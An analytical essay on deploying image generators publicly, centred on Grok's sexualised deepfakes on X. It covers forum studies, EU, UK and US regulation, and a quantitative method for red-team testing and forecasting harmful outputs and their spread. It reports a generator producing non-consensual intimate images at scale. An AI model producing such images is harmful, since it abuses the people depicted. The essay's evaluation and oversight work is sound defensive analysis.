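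Much of the material came from models that anyone can download. Among these, one model family accounted for about 43% of the images, and one video model for 66.5% of the videos. These shares rely on a commercial detector's estimate of which model made each file, but they suggest that tighter rules on Grok or Sora would have left much of this board's output unaffected.

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) examined 282,154 comments on another 4chan board and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit, from June to November 2025. Technically skilled users gathered on 4chan, where they exchanged files and advice. Less skilled users were more active on Reddit, where the researchers found links to 54 commercial services for making such images. The model mentioned most on 4chan came up 1,049 times there and 18 times on Reddit.

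On 4chan, users also shared 156 files for adapting models to particular people, covering 141 female celebrities. Judging by the images and videos in the other study, an evaluator who relied on these files would overestimate how much the problem is concentrated among famous women. The files may underrepresent private people because strangers have little use for a file showing someone they don't know.

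Learning to use downloadable models takes some effort. Medeiros and colleagues linked 56.3% of the cases in which a newcomer started making images to experienced members who taught others. Some of those newcomers might have learned without help, but judging by this figure, moving from a public chatbot to a downloadable model seems to take more effort than opening another app.

### How much production moves elsewhere

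The best-documented moves involve people who already belonged to a community. In February 2018 Reddit banned its main deepfake forum, which had more than 90,000 subscribers. Ding and colleagues report that many of them moved to MrDeepFakes, but don't say what proportion. Medeiros and colleagues found that when sites restricted files, users shared them through temporary file hosts and private messaging groups instead. These people knew where to find one another and had a lasting interest in the material, so closing one site disrupted them relatively little.

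Such a community can also grow large without a built-in audience. Conger and colleagues report that the largest specialised forum held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The 4chan board in the 2026 study gained 8,203 videos in 41 days, a pace that would produce 43,000 in about seven months. The comparison is loose, since the first figure is the number of videos on a site at one time and the second is the number of new posts, many of them only a few seconds long. But it shows that substantial abuse continues despite restrictions on mainstream products.

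The same board provides a rough test of whether Grok's users moved there. Researchers began collecting the board's posts 13 days after X announced its restrictions on 14 January. During the surge, Grok's account made roughly 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. If 1% of those had moved to the board, they would have added 2,000 items a day, more than three times everything the researchers found. Unfulfilled requests can't explain the difference, because the board received only about 410 requests a day.

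Very little of Grok's volume reappeared on that board, but it may have gone elsewhere. Some users could have switched to Grok's private app and others to commercial apps that need no technical skill. Medeiros and colleagues cite investigations that found more than 100 such apps in Apple's and Google's app stores. Many of Grok's images were also milder than the board's, and people who wanted a bikini picture may have had no interest in a forum for explicit material. Neither forum study followed users between services, so they can't show how many people gave up.

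Many casual users probably did, since leaving Grok's account meant losing its ready audience. A commercial app may be as fast, but the user has to find it, perhaps pay for it, and post the result under their own account.

Displacement also affects some harms more than others, because users may publicly post only a few of the images they remake elsewhere. Suppose new restrictions stop 80 of the 100 harmful images that the public account in the earlier example posts each day. If users remake 20 of those 80 with private tools, the number of images made falls by 60 instead of 80. If they post only 5% of the remade images, as in the private app example, the number in public view still falls by 79.

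The 5% may be too low, because the people who switch tools are probably the most determined. If they posted all 20 images, public exposure would also fall by only 60.

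## What laws and developers' safety policies require

A company that connects its image generator to a social network may take on new legal duties without changing the model. Platform laws cover services that carry material between users, and some require a risk assessment before a major new feature launches. Laws on AI models and tools also apply to private apps, but their requirements depend much less on how many people see each output.

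### Assessment before launch in EU platform law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on "very large" platforms and search engines. The European Commission can give this status to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) describes these as the platforms "with the widest reach" and therefore the most potential for impact.

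Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires these companies to assess "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights such as privacy. They must do this at least once a year and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must act on what they find and, as the European Commission explains, undergo an independent audit every year.

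The duty to assess before launch depends on what is new in the service, so it can apply even if the model is old. For example, letting an existing image model reply in public threads could trigger it. But the Act doesn't define "critical", so the company makes the first judgement about whether its feature needs an assessment.

The assessment must consider how severe and probable each harm is. Under Article 34(2), it must also consider how amplification and rapid spread affect the risk. That comes close to requiring an estimate of reach, although the Act gives no method for making one.

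On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened a case against X over Grok. It is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, and whether X sent it a special risk report before launching them. The Commission's announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), reprinted by IT-Online, lists possible breaches of Articles 34 (assessment), 35 (mitigation) and 42 (reporting). X could have breached the duty to assess Grok before launch even if no harmful image had ever appeared, and a careful assessment wouldn't excuse weak safeguards.

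The Commission also extended an earlier investigation of X's recommendation system to cover a planned switch to one based on Grok. After the switch, Grok could both generate images and affect which posts people see, so testing only the image generator would miss part of Grok's influence.

The case was still open on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle called for meaningful consequences in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Bellissens explains in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (2026) that the Commission could meanwhile impose temporary measures or accept commitments from X.

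The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises how Meta assessed the risk of scam adverts, which the Commission says gained billions of views in the EU. The company had identified the risk in its first four annual reports, but the Commission provisionally found that Meta had not properly assessed the risk's severity and probability or sufficiently examined specific tactics, such as AI-made adverts that impersonate public figures. By the same standard, an assessment of Grok that mentioned deepfakes in general but ignored edits posted under the victim's own photograph would probably be inadequate.

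The Commission took about 31 months to reach those preliminary findings. At that pace, it would reach its findings on Grok in the second half of 2028. One case is a poor basis for a forecast, but platforms can change their products many times before a ruling. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### Which versions of Grok belong to X

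X has produced three annual risk reports under the DSA, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok. The omission from the first report is weak evidence of neglect, because X's *Report Setting Out the Results of Twitter International Unlimited Company Risk Assessment* (2023) dates from September 2023 and X has deployed Grok since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). The omission is harder to defend in the later reports, particularly in any that X prepared after the Grok account began generating images in March 2025.

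Vergnolle also found that one of the reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" because X considered its controls adequate. The report's discussion of protecting minors dealt mostly with age checks and controls on minors' access to the platform. Those measures do little for a child who has never used X but appears in a photograph that someone else edits.

Vergnolle, a legal scholar, identifies three variants of Grok and concludes, drawing on corporate law, that each is either part of X or one of the "related systems" that Article 34 also covers. X might argue that Grok is a separate service, and the Commission has not yet ruled on the question.

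The argument is strongest for the public account, which posts on X. The chatbot built into X is also part of what X offers, even though conversations with it are private. The standalone app is the hardest case. It shares a model with the account, but if that were enough to make it a related system, a platform might have to assess every outside product that shares a model with one of its own features.

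Even if the app fell outside X's service, X would still have to consider sexual deepfakes that users upload, whichever tool made them, because Article 34 also covers risks from how people use a platform. But X could respond by removing the posts. The Commission could more easily demand changes to the generator if the app were treated as a related system.

### UK duties and the limits of Ofcom's powers

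The basic duties in the UK's Online Safety Act apply to services of any size. Under section 9, a service that lets users share material with one another must assess the risk of illegal content, and must repeat the assessment before making any significant change to its design or operation. "Significant" is probably a lower bar than "critical", so the UK duty may also apply to smaller changes.

The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X on 12 January 2026. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the duty to assess illegal content took effect on 16 March 2025. Grok's public account could make images from text descriptions by the end of that month. It began editing photographs in about April 2025, and X added its "Edit Image" button in December. Ofcom could therefore ask whether X reassessed the risk before adding either editing feature,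 but it hasn't published a finding.

According to Ofcom's own update, it had narrowed its investigation of X to illegal content, but was still gathering evidence and had not reached the provisional notice that must come before a finding against X. A decision therefore seems to have been less close than The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) suggested in October, when it reported that the investigation had entered a phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

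Ofcom also planned to test the deployment itself. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026) describes an audit in February and March 2026 using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. Unlike a test of the model alone, this could show what an ordinary user of X was able to do. But X had already restricted the account in January, so the audit was too late to measure the earlier failure rate.

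The Act does much less to regulate private generators. In February, Ofcom (2026) said that it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images with the standalone Grok service. If a chatbot makes an image without searching the internet, the Act covers the image only if it is pornographic or users can share it with other users of the chatbot. The main duty for pornographic images is to keep children from seeing them, which doesn't protect the adults depicted.

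The Act's duties on illegal content would therefore apply if someone made an abusive image through the public account, but not if someone made the same image with the same model in a private app. However, since 6 February 2026, UK law has made it unlawful for users themselves to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one, even in private.

Ofcom is also adding to its codes of practice, which set out how platforms can meet their duties. In the June 2025 consultation behind its *Statement* (2025) on additional safety measures, Ofcom proposed that platforms keep material with signs of illegality out of recommendations until they have reviewed it, and that they use digital fingerprints to find known intimate images. By September 2026, Ofcom (2026) was warning companies that they had only weeks to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images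 and deepfakes.

Pausing recommendations would limit a post's spread but leave the original in place. That could greatly reduce the audience for a false news picture. It would do less for a woman whose edited photograph appears under her own post, because people who know her are likely to open the thread anyway. Fingerprints can't catch a newly generated image, because it won't match anything in a database.

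### Removal within 48 hours

The US Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person pictured or their representative. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann et al., 2026) reports that the UK has also adopted a 48-hour rule, while EU law sets no fixed deadline.

A typical Twitter post gets half of its direct reactions within 24 minutes, and the 48-hour deadline is 120 times as long. The deadline also excludes the time the victim takes to find the image. A platform could comply every time and still show most of these images to most of their eventual viewers. The rule is more useful against images that people could otherwise keep finding through searches for months.

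Shultz and colleagues also found that most of the harm was on small sites, often based outside the EU, that fall below the size threshold for the DSA's strongest duties. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to sexual deepfakes. Only eight of the 50, all women, had manipulated images live on the sites. Other matches included pages that advertised a "nudifier" tool beside a politician's name.

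### The EU ban on nudification systems

The EU has since regulated the tools themselves. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, bans systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

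A developer can break the rule without building a tool specifically for this purpose. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the ban applies to a provider if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate technical safeguards. Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists safeguards discussed in the law's preamble, including filtering training data, training models to refuse, and checking requests and outputs. All of them act on the generator, and none delays posting or limits resharing.

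The ban closes much of the gap Ofcom described, because it covers private apps as well as public accounts. But its definition is narrower than the ones researchers used to count Grok's images. It refers to "intimate parts" and sexually explicit activities, so some of the bikini pictures may fall outside it, even if they were humiliating.

The word "reproducible" could also be hard to apply at scale. If a generator fulfils 1% of requests for banned images, an inspector who makes 50 independent requests will get no banned image about 60% of the time. At the same failure rate, the public account in the earlier example publishes 100 banned images a day. An inspection that is adequate for a small private app may be much too short for a popular account.

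The ban is narrower for a company that uses someone else's system (a "deployer") than for the provider. According to Cuatrecasas, it applies to a deployer only if the company uses the system specifically to make banned material. A social network that added an outside developer's generator for general use might therefore escape this ban, even if it chose to publish every picture automatically. Its defence would be weaker if it offered the generator under its own name, because the AI Act could then treat it as the provider.

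### Reach in the EU's code for advanced models

The AI Act also has rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform many kinds of tasks. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. xAI signed that chapter in 2025.

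The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lists "release and distribution strategies" among the potential sources of risk that companies should consider, along with the number of people and businesses using a model. It also states that some risks grow with a model's reach, spread faster than safeguards can respond, or are difficult to reverse. The list follows the AI Act's preamble (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models*).

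Several features of the code weaken this in practice. Companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Non-consensual intimate images appear only in a longer list of examples that companies draw on when looking for other risks. To count as systemic, a risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A company could argue that putting someone in a bikini doesn't meet this condition, because much simpler image models can do it.

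Harmful manipulation relates more closely to distribution, because the code defines it partly as targeting "large populations". But the definition emphasises a model's ability to persuade. A crude false picture that reaches ten million people could do more damage than a persuasive message that reaches ten, even though the message would score higher on a test of persuasion.

The code requires evaluations to match how people are expected to use a model, including the software and tools around it. Such an evaluation, run with the account's instructions and real threads, could have helped xAI catch the antisemitic replies of July 2025. But the code wouldn't have required xAI to estimate how many people would see them.

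The code's deadlines for reporting incidents are long by the standards of a social network, where Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. For example, a company has up to 15 days after learning of its model's involvement to report serious harm to someone's health or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

### Developers' own frameworks

Developers of advanced models also publish safety frameworks, which typically set capability levels at which the company will add safeguards or delay a release. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a template for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the EU code. Like most real frameworks, it focuses on catastrophic risks. Abuse that severely harms each victim but falls far short of a catastrophe usually comes under a company's ordinary usage rules instead.

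The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories and said it would instead address it through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The revised framework focused on harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

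There is a reasonable case for that decision. Whether a persuasive message does harm depends on who sends it and how many people receive it, which misuse investigators can examine but a capability test can't measure. But for the tracked categories, OpenAI commits to testing a model and adding safeguards before release if it reaches a threshold. OpenAI makes no such commitment in its usage rules, and most investigations begin after the misuse has started.

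Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. OpenAI must still assess manipulation for its most advanced models because it signed the EU code. All three documents start from what a model can do. None sets a threshold for reach or requires a new evaluation solely because a company starts publishing outputs automatically.

### The gap between model rules and platform rules

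The table compares how the main rules treat the same generator in two channels.

| Rule | Private app | Public account on X | How audience size matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Covered only if it belongs to a very large service or qualifies as one | Covered | Platforms must consider amplification |
| UK Online Safety Act | Mostly outside, except for search and pornography | Covered | Platforms must assess and limit the spread of illegal content |
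| US Take It Down Act | Outside until someone posts the image on a platform | Covered after a removal request | No effect on the deadline |
| EU nudification ban | Covered | Covered | No explicit role |
| EU code for advanced models | Covered if the model is advanced enough | Covered if the model is advanced enough | One possible source of risk |

Under the rules in the table, a company may not have to estimate how far a false news picture could spread. Suppose a social network with 10 million users in the EU adds a public account that runs a modest image model. The network is too small for the DSA's risk assessments, and the model isn't advanced enough for the code's safety chapter. The picture isn't intimate and usually isn't illegal. The AI Act requires the generator to mark its output as AI-made in a form that software can read, but it doesn't require the company to estimate the picture's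 spread. The draft guidance on AI and elections described in the European Commission's *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines* wouldn't apply either, because it is for very large services.

"Reach" can mean the number of people who use a service or the number who see an output. The code's measure is the number of people who use a model, and the DSA's threshold is based on the number who use a service. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, report that ChatGPT's search feature had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, well above the DSA's threshold of 45 million. They argue that ChatGPT should therefore have the same duties as very large search engines and platforms. But most ChatGPT answers have only one reader, while an image account with only 10,000 users could show strangers far more material if its posts spread.

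The number of users helps predict how many harmful requests a generator will receive, and the number of viewers helps predict how much harm each unblocked output will do. A company could satisfy a rule for models by reporting the number of users and a rule for platforms by studying the number of viewers, without combining the two.

The Digital Omnibus may make that easier to fix. It extends the oversight of the Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most advanced models, to many AI systems inside very large platforms. The office could ask a company like X for both figures the calculation needs from the same deployment: the generator's failure rate and the number of views each harmful image received before removal.

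## How to include amplification in a safety evaluation

A regulator with a generator's failure rate, request logs and view counts could estimate the harm it has already done. A company that is about to connect a generator to a social network has to forecast those figures. It can do so in eight steps:

1. Test the whole deployment, including its instructions, its filters and the threads or photographs it will respond to.
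2. Estimate how many harmful requests it will receive in that channel.
3. Measure its failure rate on requests like those.
4. Estimate what share of the harmful outputs users or the system will post.
5. Estimate how many views each one will get before removal, including the chance of a very large audience.
6. Count the harm from making outputs separately from the harm from viewing them.
7. Choose safeguards and repeat the calculation with them in place.
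8. Launch in stages and compare the forecast with what happens.

### The harm formula

With M again standing for the harm from making one output, the expected harm from a whole deployment is

H = N × h × f × (M + p × S)

Here N is the number of requests, h is the share of them that are harmful, f is the failure rate, p is the share of harmful outputs that someone posts, and S is the average further harm from a posted output. If every view does the same harm, S is that harm multiplied by the average number of views, V. The expected number of harmful views is then

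N × h × f × p × V

V includes views from resharing. An average of 200 views could come from a cascade of 10 shares with 20 views per share. The expected cascade size is 10 shares when R is 0.9.

Each factor has to describe harmful material, not the platform's content in general. A shocking picture may get more views than an ordinary post, so using the average for all posts could make V too low. The evaluator should also run the calculation separately for each category of material, because filters may miss more political hoaxes than nude images, and the two do different kinds of harm.

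### A worked example

The table adds total requests and views to the earlier example of one image generator offered as a private app and as a public account. All the figures are invented.

| | Private app | Public account |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 10 million | 10 million |
| Harmful requests (0.1%) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful images made (1% failure rate) | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful images posted | 5 (5%) | 100 (all) |
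| Harmful views (200 per posted image) | 1,000 | 20,000 |

To reduce views of the public account's harmful images to 1,000 through refusals alone, the company would have to cut the account's failure rate from 1% to 0.05%, so that it posted only 5 of them a day.

That target suits a false news image, but the comparison changes for intimate images. Suppose that making one does as much harm as 1,000 views of it. Each product makes 100 images, which counts as 100,000 units of harm. Views add 1,000 units for the app and 20,000 for the account, so the account does only about 19% more harm in total. A failure rate of 0.84% would make the account as harmful as the app, but the app itself does a great deal of harm, so the company would need to lower the failure rate of both.

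The figure of 1,000 is a moral judgement that no experiment can determine. An evaluator should therefore report the number of images made and the number of views side by side, so readers can apply their own weights.

### How many tests a low failure rate needs

If the true failure rate is f, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below f, an evaluator needs enough passing tests to bring that chance down to 5%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that this takes 299 tests for a rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The same formula gives about 5,990 for 0.05%. As a shortcut, the "rule of three" puts the upper limit on the rate at about 3/n after n tests without a failure.

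The company in the example would therefore need about 300 tests without a failure to show that the private app's failure rate is below 1%, and about 6,000 to show that the public account's is below 0.05%. Even a system with a true failure rate of 0.01%, a fifth of the allowed rate, would have only a 55% chance of getting through 6,000 tests without a failure. A plan that allowed for one failure would need about 9,500 tests. The company has to choose its plan in advance, because adding tests until the result looks good would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

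Test requests are often not independent, because evaluators write many of them as variations on a few templates. The usual correction, which Kaur treats as an approximation, multiplies the number of tests needed by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests in each family of variations and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the number needed rises from 6,000 to 11,400.

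Running the same request several times can reveal requests that succeed only occasionally, but it doesn't solve the problem. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run of a request to the language model Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority result from 20 runs only 92.5% of the time. Occasional successes are especially important on a public account, where one success shows every reader of the thread what to ask for.

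Evaluators need to report how many outputs failed, as well as how many requests produced a failure. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older chatbot. Anthropic took five responses to each of 328 requests and reported that four requests had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. It didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is the rate that matters for an account that posts every response.

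Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to forecast how likely the most dangerous request in a much larger set is to produce a harmful output. They estimate this probability, q, for each request in the test. It may be well below 1% for requests that seem to fail. They convert each probability into a score, −log(−log q), and look at the ten highest. Among these, the logarithm of the share of requests that exceed a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Extending the line gives the forecast.

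In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000. Their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That is accurate enough to warn of a problem but too rough to certify a rate of 0.05%. The method also depends on the test requests resembling the real ones. Data from a small trial with real users can help make the test requests realistic, but users may later change what they ask for.

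Standard test sets don't look much like ordinary use. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On a measure of textual similarity, requests in the test sets scored about 0.18 against one another and about 0.06 against the real queries. Because the real queries came from ordinary use, the comparison doesn't show how closely the tests match deliberate attacks. But a company can't assume that a model that passes a public test set will also be safe when people use it in replies to one another's photographs.

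### Safeguards when harmful requests increase

A company can start its forecast of harmful requests with logs from an existing product, but rare requests are hard to count. In the example, 10,000 of the 10 million daily requests are harmful. An automatic classifier that found all of them but wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones would flag another 99,900, making the total about 11 times the true number. People need to check a random sample of the flagged requests, and another of the unflagged ones to find what the classifier missed.

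Now suppose that public posting raises harmful requests tenfold, to 100,000 a day, while the total stays at 10 million. With a 1% failure rate, the account would post 1,000 harmful images and cause 200,000 harmful views. To match the private app's 1,000 views through refusals alone, it would need a failure rate of 0.005%, and showing that would take about 60,000 tests with no failures.

The table compares some alternatives. The prompt appears before the system makes an image. The preview shows the finished image only to the requester, who then decides whether to post it.

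| Safeguard | Harmful images made | Harmful images posted | Harmful views |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| Prompt that stops 9% of harmful requests | 910 | 910 | 182,000 |
| Private preview, with 20% posted | 1,000 | 200 | 40,000 |
| Failure rate cut to 0.1% | 100 | 100 | 20,000 |
| Private preview and failure rate of 0.1% | 100 | 20 | 4,000 |

The 9% is the share of prompted replies that Twitter users cancelled. The 20% is a guess, higher than the private app's 5% because posting from a preview takes only one tap. A preview might also reduce the number of harmful requests, because fewer of the results would be public for others to copy.

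Stricter refusals do better than the preview on both counts here, but they can block many harmless requests. If the stricter filter wrongly refused an extra 1% of the 9.9 million harmless requests, it would block 99,000 a day to prevent 900 harmful images, or 110 requests for each image prevented. The preview blocks no requests, but everyone who wants to post has to tap once more.

The best choice therefore depends on the kind of image. Strict refusals suit requests to undress a named person, and a preview suits ambiguous requests, such as one for a realistic picture of a politician. The company can use both measures on the same account.

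### Measuring the harm from each view

Two pictures with the same number of views can do very different amounts of harm. In a study of Facebook news stories about COVID-19 vaccines, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) accounted for this by measuring exposure and persuasion separately and then multiplying them. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes the method.

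In randomised experiments, thousands of survey participants saw headlines from 130 stories and reported whether they intended to get vaccinated. The one reliable predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful to health. The researchers used people's ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of 13,206 links widely viewed on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. They then combined each prediction with the number of users who viewed the link.

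Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation were more persuasive per view but received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the research, reports that the flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, compared with 2.28 points for unflagged stories that cast doubt on vaccines, a 46-fold difference. One mainstream newspaper's headline, about a doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination, had 54.9 million views, while all the flagged links together had 8.7 million.

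The absolute figures are uncertain because survey participants read the headlines, whereas Facebook users can scroll past them, and because a tenth sceptical headline may persuade someone less than the first. Inattention probably weakens the effect of both kinds of link, so the ratio between the two figures is more trustworthy than either figure alone.

A company could adapt the method to false news images. It could show volunteers a sample of its generator's outputs, measure how many believed each one, use the results to predict the effect of the rest, and multiply each image's effect by its views. The sample should include images that break no rule, since fact-checkers had not flagged the most damaging links in the vaccine study.

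The method doesn't suit intimate images of real people, because showing the images to volunteers would repeat the abuse. Interviews with people who have been targeted are a better guide to the harm. They could also help an evaluator decide how much more weight to give a view by a classmate or colleague than one by a stranger.

### Forecasting despite unpredictable virality

Evidence suggests that it is hard to forecast how many views a single post will get. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) used 852 million tweets to predict how many retweets a link would get, using only information available before it was posted. Information about the content explained less than 5% of the variation. The best model explained 48%, mostly because it included how many retweets the same user's earlier posts had received. In simulations, even small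 gaps in knowledge sharply reduced the best possible accuracy, so better models may not help much.

The average size of many cascades is far easier to predict than the size of a single one. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier model that explained only about 34% of the variation in size between individual cascades, but 98% of the variation in average size. An evaluation of a whole deployment mostly needs the average, because it covers hundreds or thousands of posts.

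Total views vary more, relative to their average, when there are fewer harmful posts. Suppose that 99% of harmful posts get 100 views and 1% go viral and get 10,100, which gives the average of 200 used above. With 100 harmful posts a day, the account has no viral post on 37% of days and gets 10,000 views in total. It has one viral post on another 37% of days, for 20,000 views, and at least two on the remaining 26%, for 30,000 or more. With 1,000 harmful posts a day, the total is between about 140,000 and 270,000 on at least 95% of days. The range would be wider if one news event made many posts go viral together.

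The worst single post needs its own estimate, because a forecast of total views reveals little about how far one post could spread. Suppose that one harmful post in 100,000 reaches a million people. The chance of at least one such post in a year would be about 2% for the private app, with its 5 posts a day, about 31% with 100 posts a day, and about 97% with 1,000. A company might accept the expected number of views but decide that a 31% chance of a false picture reaching a million people is too high.

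A small trial can't directly measure a one-in-100,000 chance, but data on moderately popular posts can help estimate it. Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) found in *Can Cascades be Predicted?* that the largest cascades of Facebook photos followed a power law with an exponent of about 2.1. If that holds, cascades above a given size become about 13 times rarer for each tenfold increase in size. An evaluator could extrapolate this pattern from 10,000 views to a million, but a small error in the exponent would grow over that range. With an exponent of 2.3 instead of 2.1, posts with at least a million views would be 2.5 times rarer. The study also excluded deleted photos, so it may not describe harmful images well.

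A post's reach is easier to predict once the post has started to spread. Cheng and colleagues studied 150,572 photos with at least five reshares each, and used the first five to predict whether a photo would reach ten. They were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The speed of the early reshares was the most useful information. The picture and its caption alone gave only 56% accuracy. Separate postings of the same photo had audiences of very different sizes, so even a perfect test of the image couldn't have predicted its reach.

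A platform can use this early signal as a safeguard. Suppose it pauses every post from its generator at 1,000 views until a reviewer has checked it, and the reviewers block every harmful one. With 1,000 harmful posts a day, the pause would affect only 10 of them but would cut their total views from 200,000 to 109,000, and none would reach a million people. The pause would not help people harmed by posts with few views, such as someone whose edited picture reaches 30 classmates.

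Acting early is important because posts get most of their engagement quickly. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) examined more than 2 million Facebook posts about US news and found that 90% of engagement came within 30 hours of posting. Although Facebook removed some posts fairly quickly, in an ordinary period the removals prevented only 21% of the engagement those posts would otherwise have received.

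An evaluator should also use removal times for the kind of harm being evaluated. Truong and colleagues estimated that TikTok took an average of one day to remove illegal posts that endangered children and 54 days to remove fraud. The platform's overall average of 6 days would be a poor forecast for either.

### Launching in stages

A company could first open the public account to 1% of its users. In the original example, this trial would receive 100 harmful requests and post one harmful image a day. After 30 days, there would be a 74% chance that none of the 30 images had gone viral, and the company would then estimate an average of 100 views per image instead of 200. The company should use the trial to measure requests and posting, and use wider data from the network to account for the rare large audiences.

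Users chosen at random may also be too scattered to see and copy one another's requests, so the trial could miss the tenfold rise. Opening the account to everyone in one region or online community would make imitation more likely.

When the outcome differs from the forecast, the company should compare each factor with its forecast value. Suppose it forecasts 20,000 harmful views a day and finds 120,000, because harmful requests have tripled and views per post have doubled while the failure rate is unchanged. Training the model further to refuse might help but wouldn't address the cause. The company might instead restore a preview or stop recommending the account's posts.

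It should also decide in advance what would make it stop. For example, it could switch off automatic posting if harmful requests reach three times the forecast on any day. A rule that xAI and X had both accepted beforehand might have shortened the 11 days between the start of their crisis procedure and their main restrictions on Grok.

Other industries routinely compare forecasts with outcomes. Weidinger and colleagues (2025) cite a US database for suspected side effects of vaccines. Its reports helped researchers find a heart problem linked to COVID-19 vaccination, mainly in males aged 12 to 17, and health officials changed the recommended dosing for that group. A similar database for generators would need to record what each harmful output showed and how many people saw it.

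### Simulated users

Before launching a channel, a company could test it on simulated users, whose behaviour follows fixed rules or comes from language models. This avoids exposing anyone to harmful images, and the company can repeat the test with different safeguards. *If It Looks Like a User* (2026) describes a simulation that closely reproduced the activity of about 74,000 real users, including how unevenly posting was spread among them.

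A simulation can match typical behaviour and still get the extremes wrong. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) describes a simulation of X that did not differ significantly from real data on four average measures. But the most popular tenth of tweets received 82.5% of all views in the simulation, compared with 98.1% on the real platform, so the remaining tweets received about nine times their true share. A company using this simulation could estimate average exposure reasonably well but greatly underestimate the chance of a picture reaching millions.

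A simulation can also reproduce normal activity but wrongly predict how people respond to a safeguard. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) applies a stricter test by comparing the simulated effect of changes to a feed with the results of a field experiment on people. It also cites evidence that users simulated by language models vary less than real ones, which is a serious weakness for forecasting abuse because abuse may come from a small minority.

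Simulated users are therefore best for finding faults and choosing which safeguards to test with real users. For example, a simulation might show that an account repeats insults from a hostile thread. But it can't establish how many real users will copy a request to undress someone unless it has already predicted similar behaviour correctly.

### Harms that build up slowly

The formula counts outputs that are harmful on their own, so it gives zero for harm that comes from many acceptable ones. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a user who repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each sympathetic answer may be reasonable, but several weeks of them could make the user less willing to consider another explanation.

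Something similar could happen with a public image generator. One mildly mocking picture of a person might pass every filter and do little harm, but 50 of them in a month could amount to harassment. An evaluator could catch some of this by counting pictures of each person as well as in each category. X could have looked for accounts that repeatedly asked Grok to edit photographs of the same woman, even when each edit was within the rules.

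Effects on users' beliefs or wellbeing are harder to measure. Li and colleagues discuss a four-week randomised study of chatbot use in which the assigned types of use had no significant effect on the outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but lonely or unhappy people may have used it more. To measure these effects, a company would need to assign a feature at random, follow people for months and analyse vulnerable groups separately. Simulated users can't replace such a study, because their reports of distress give no evidence about distress in people.

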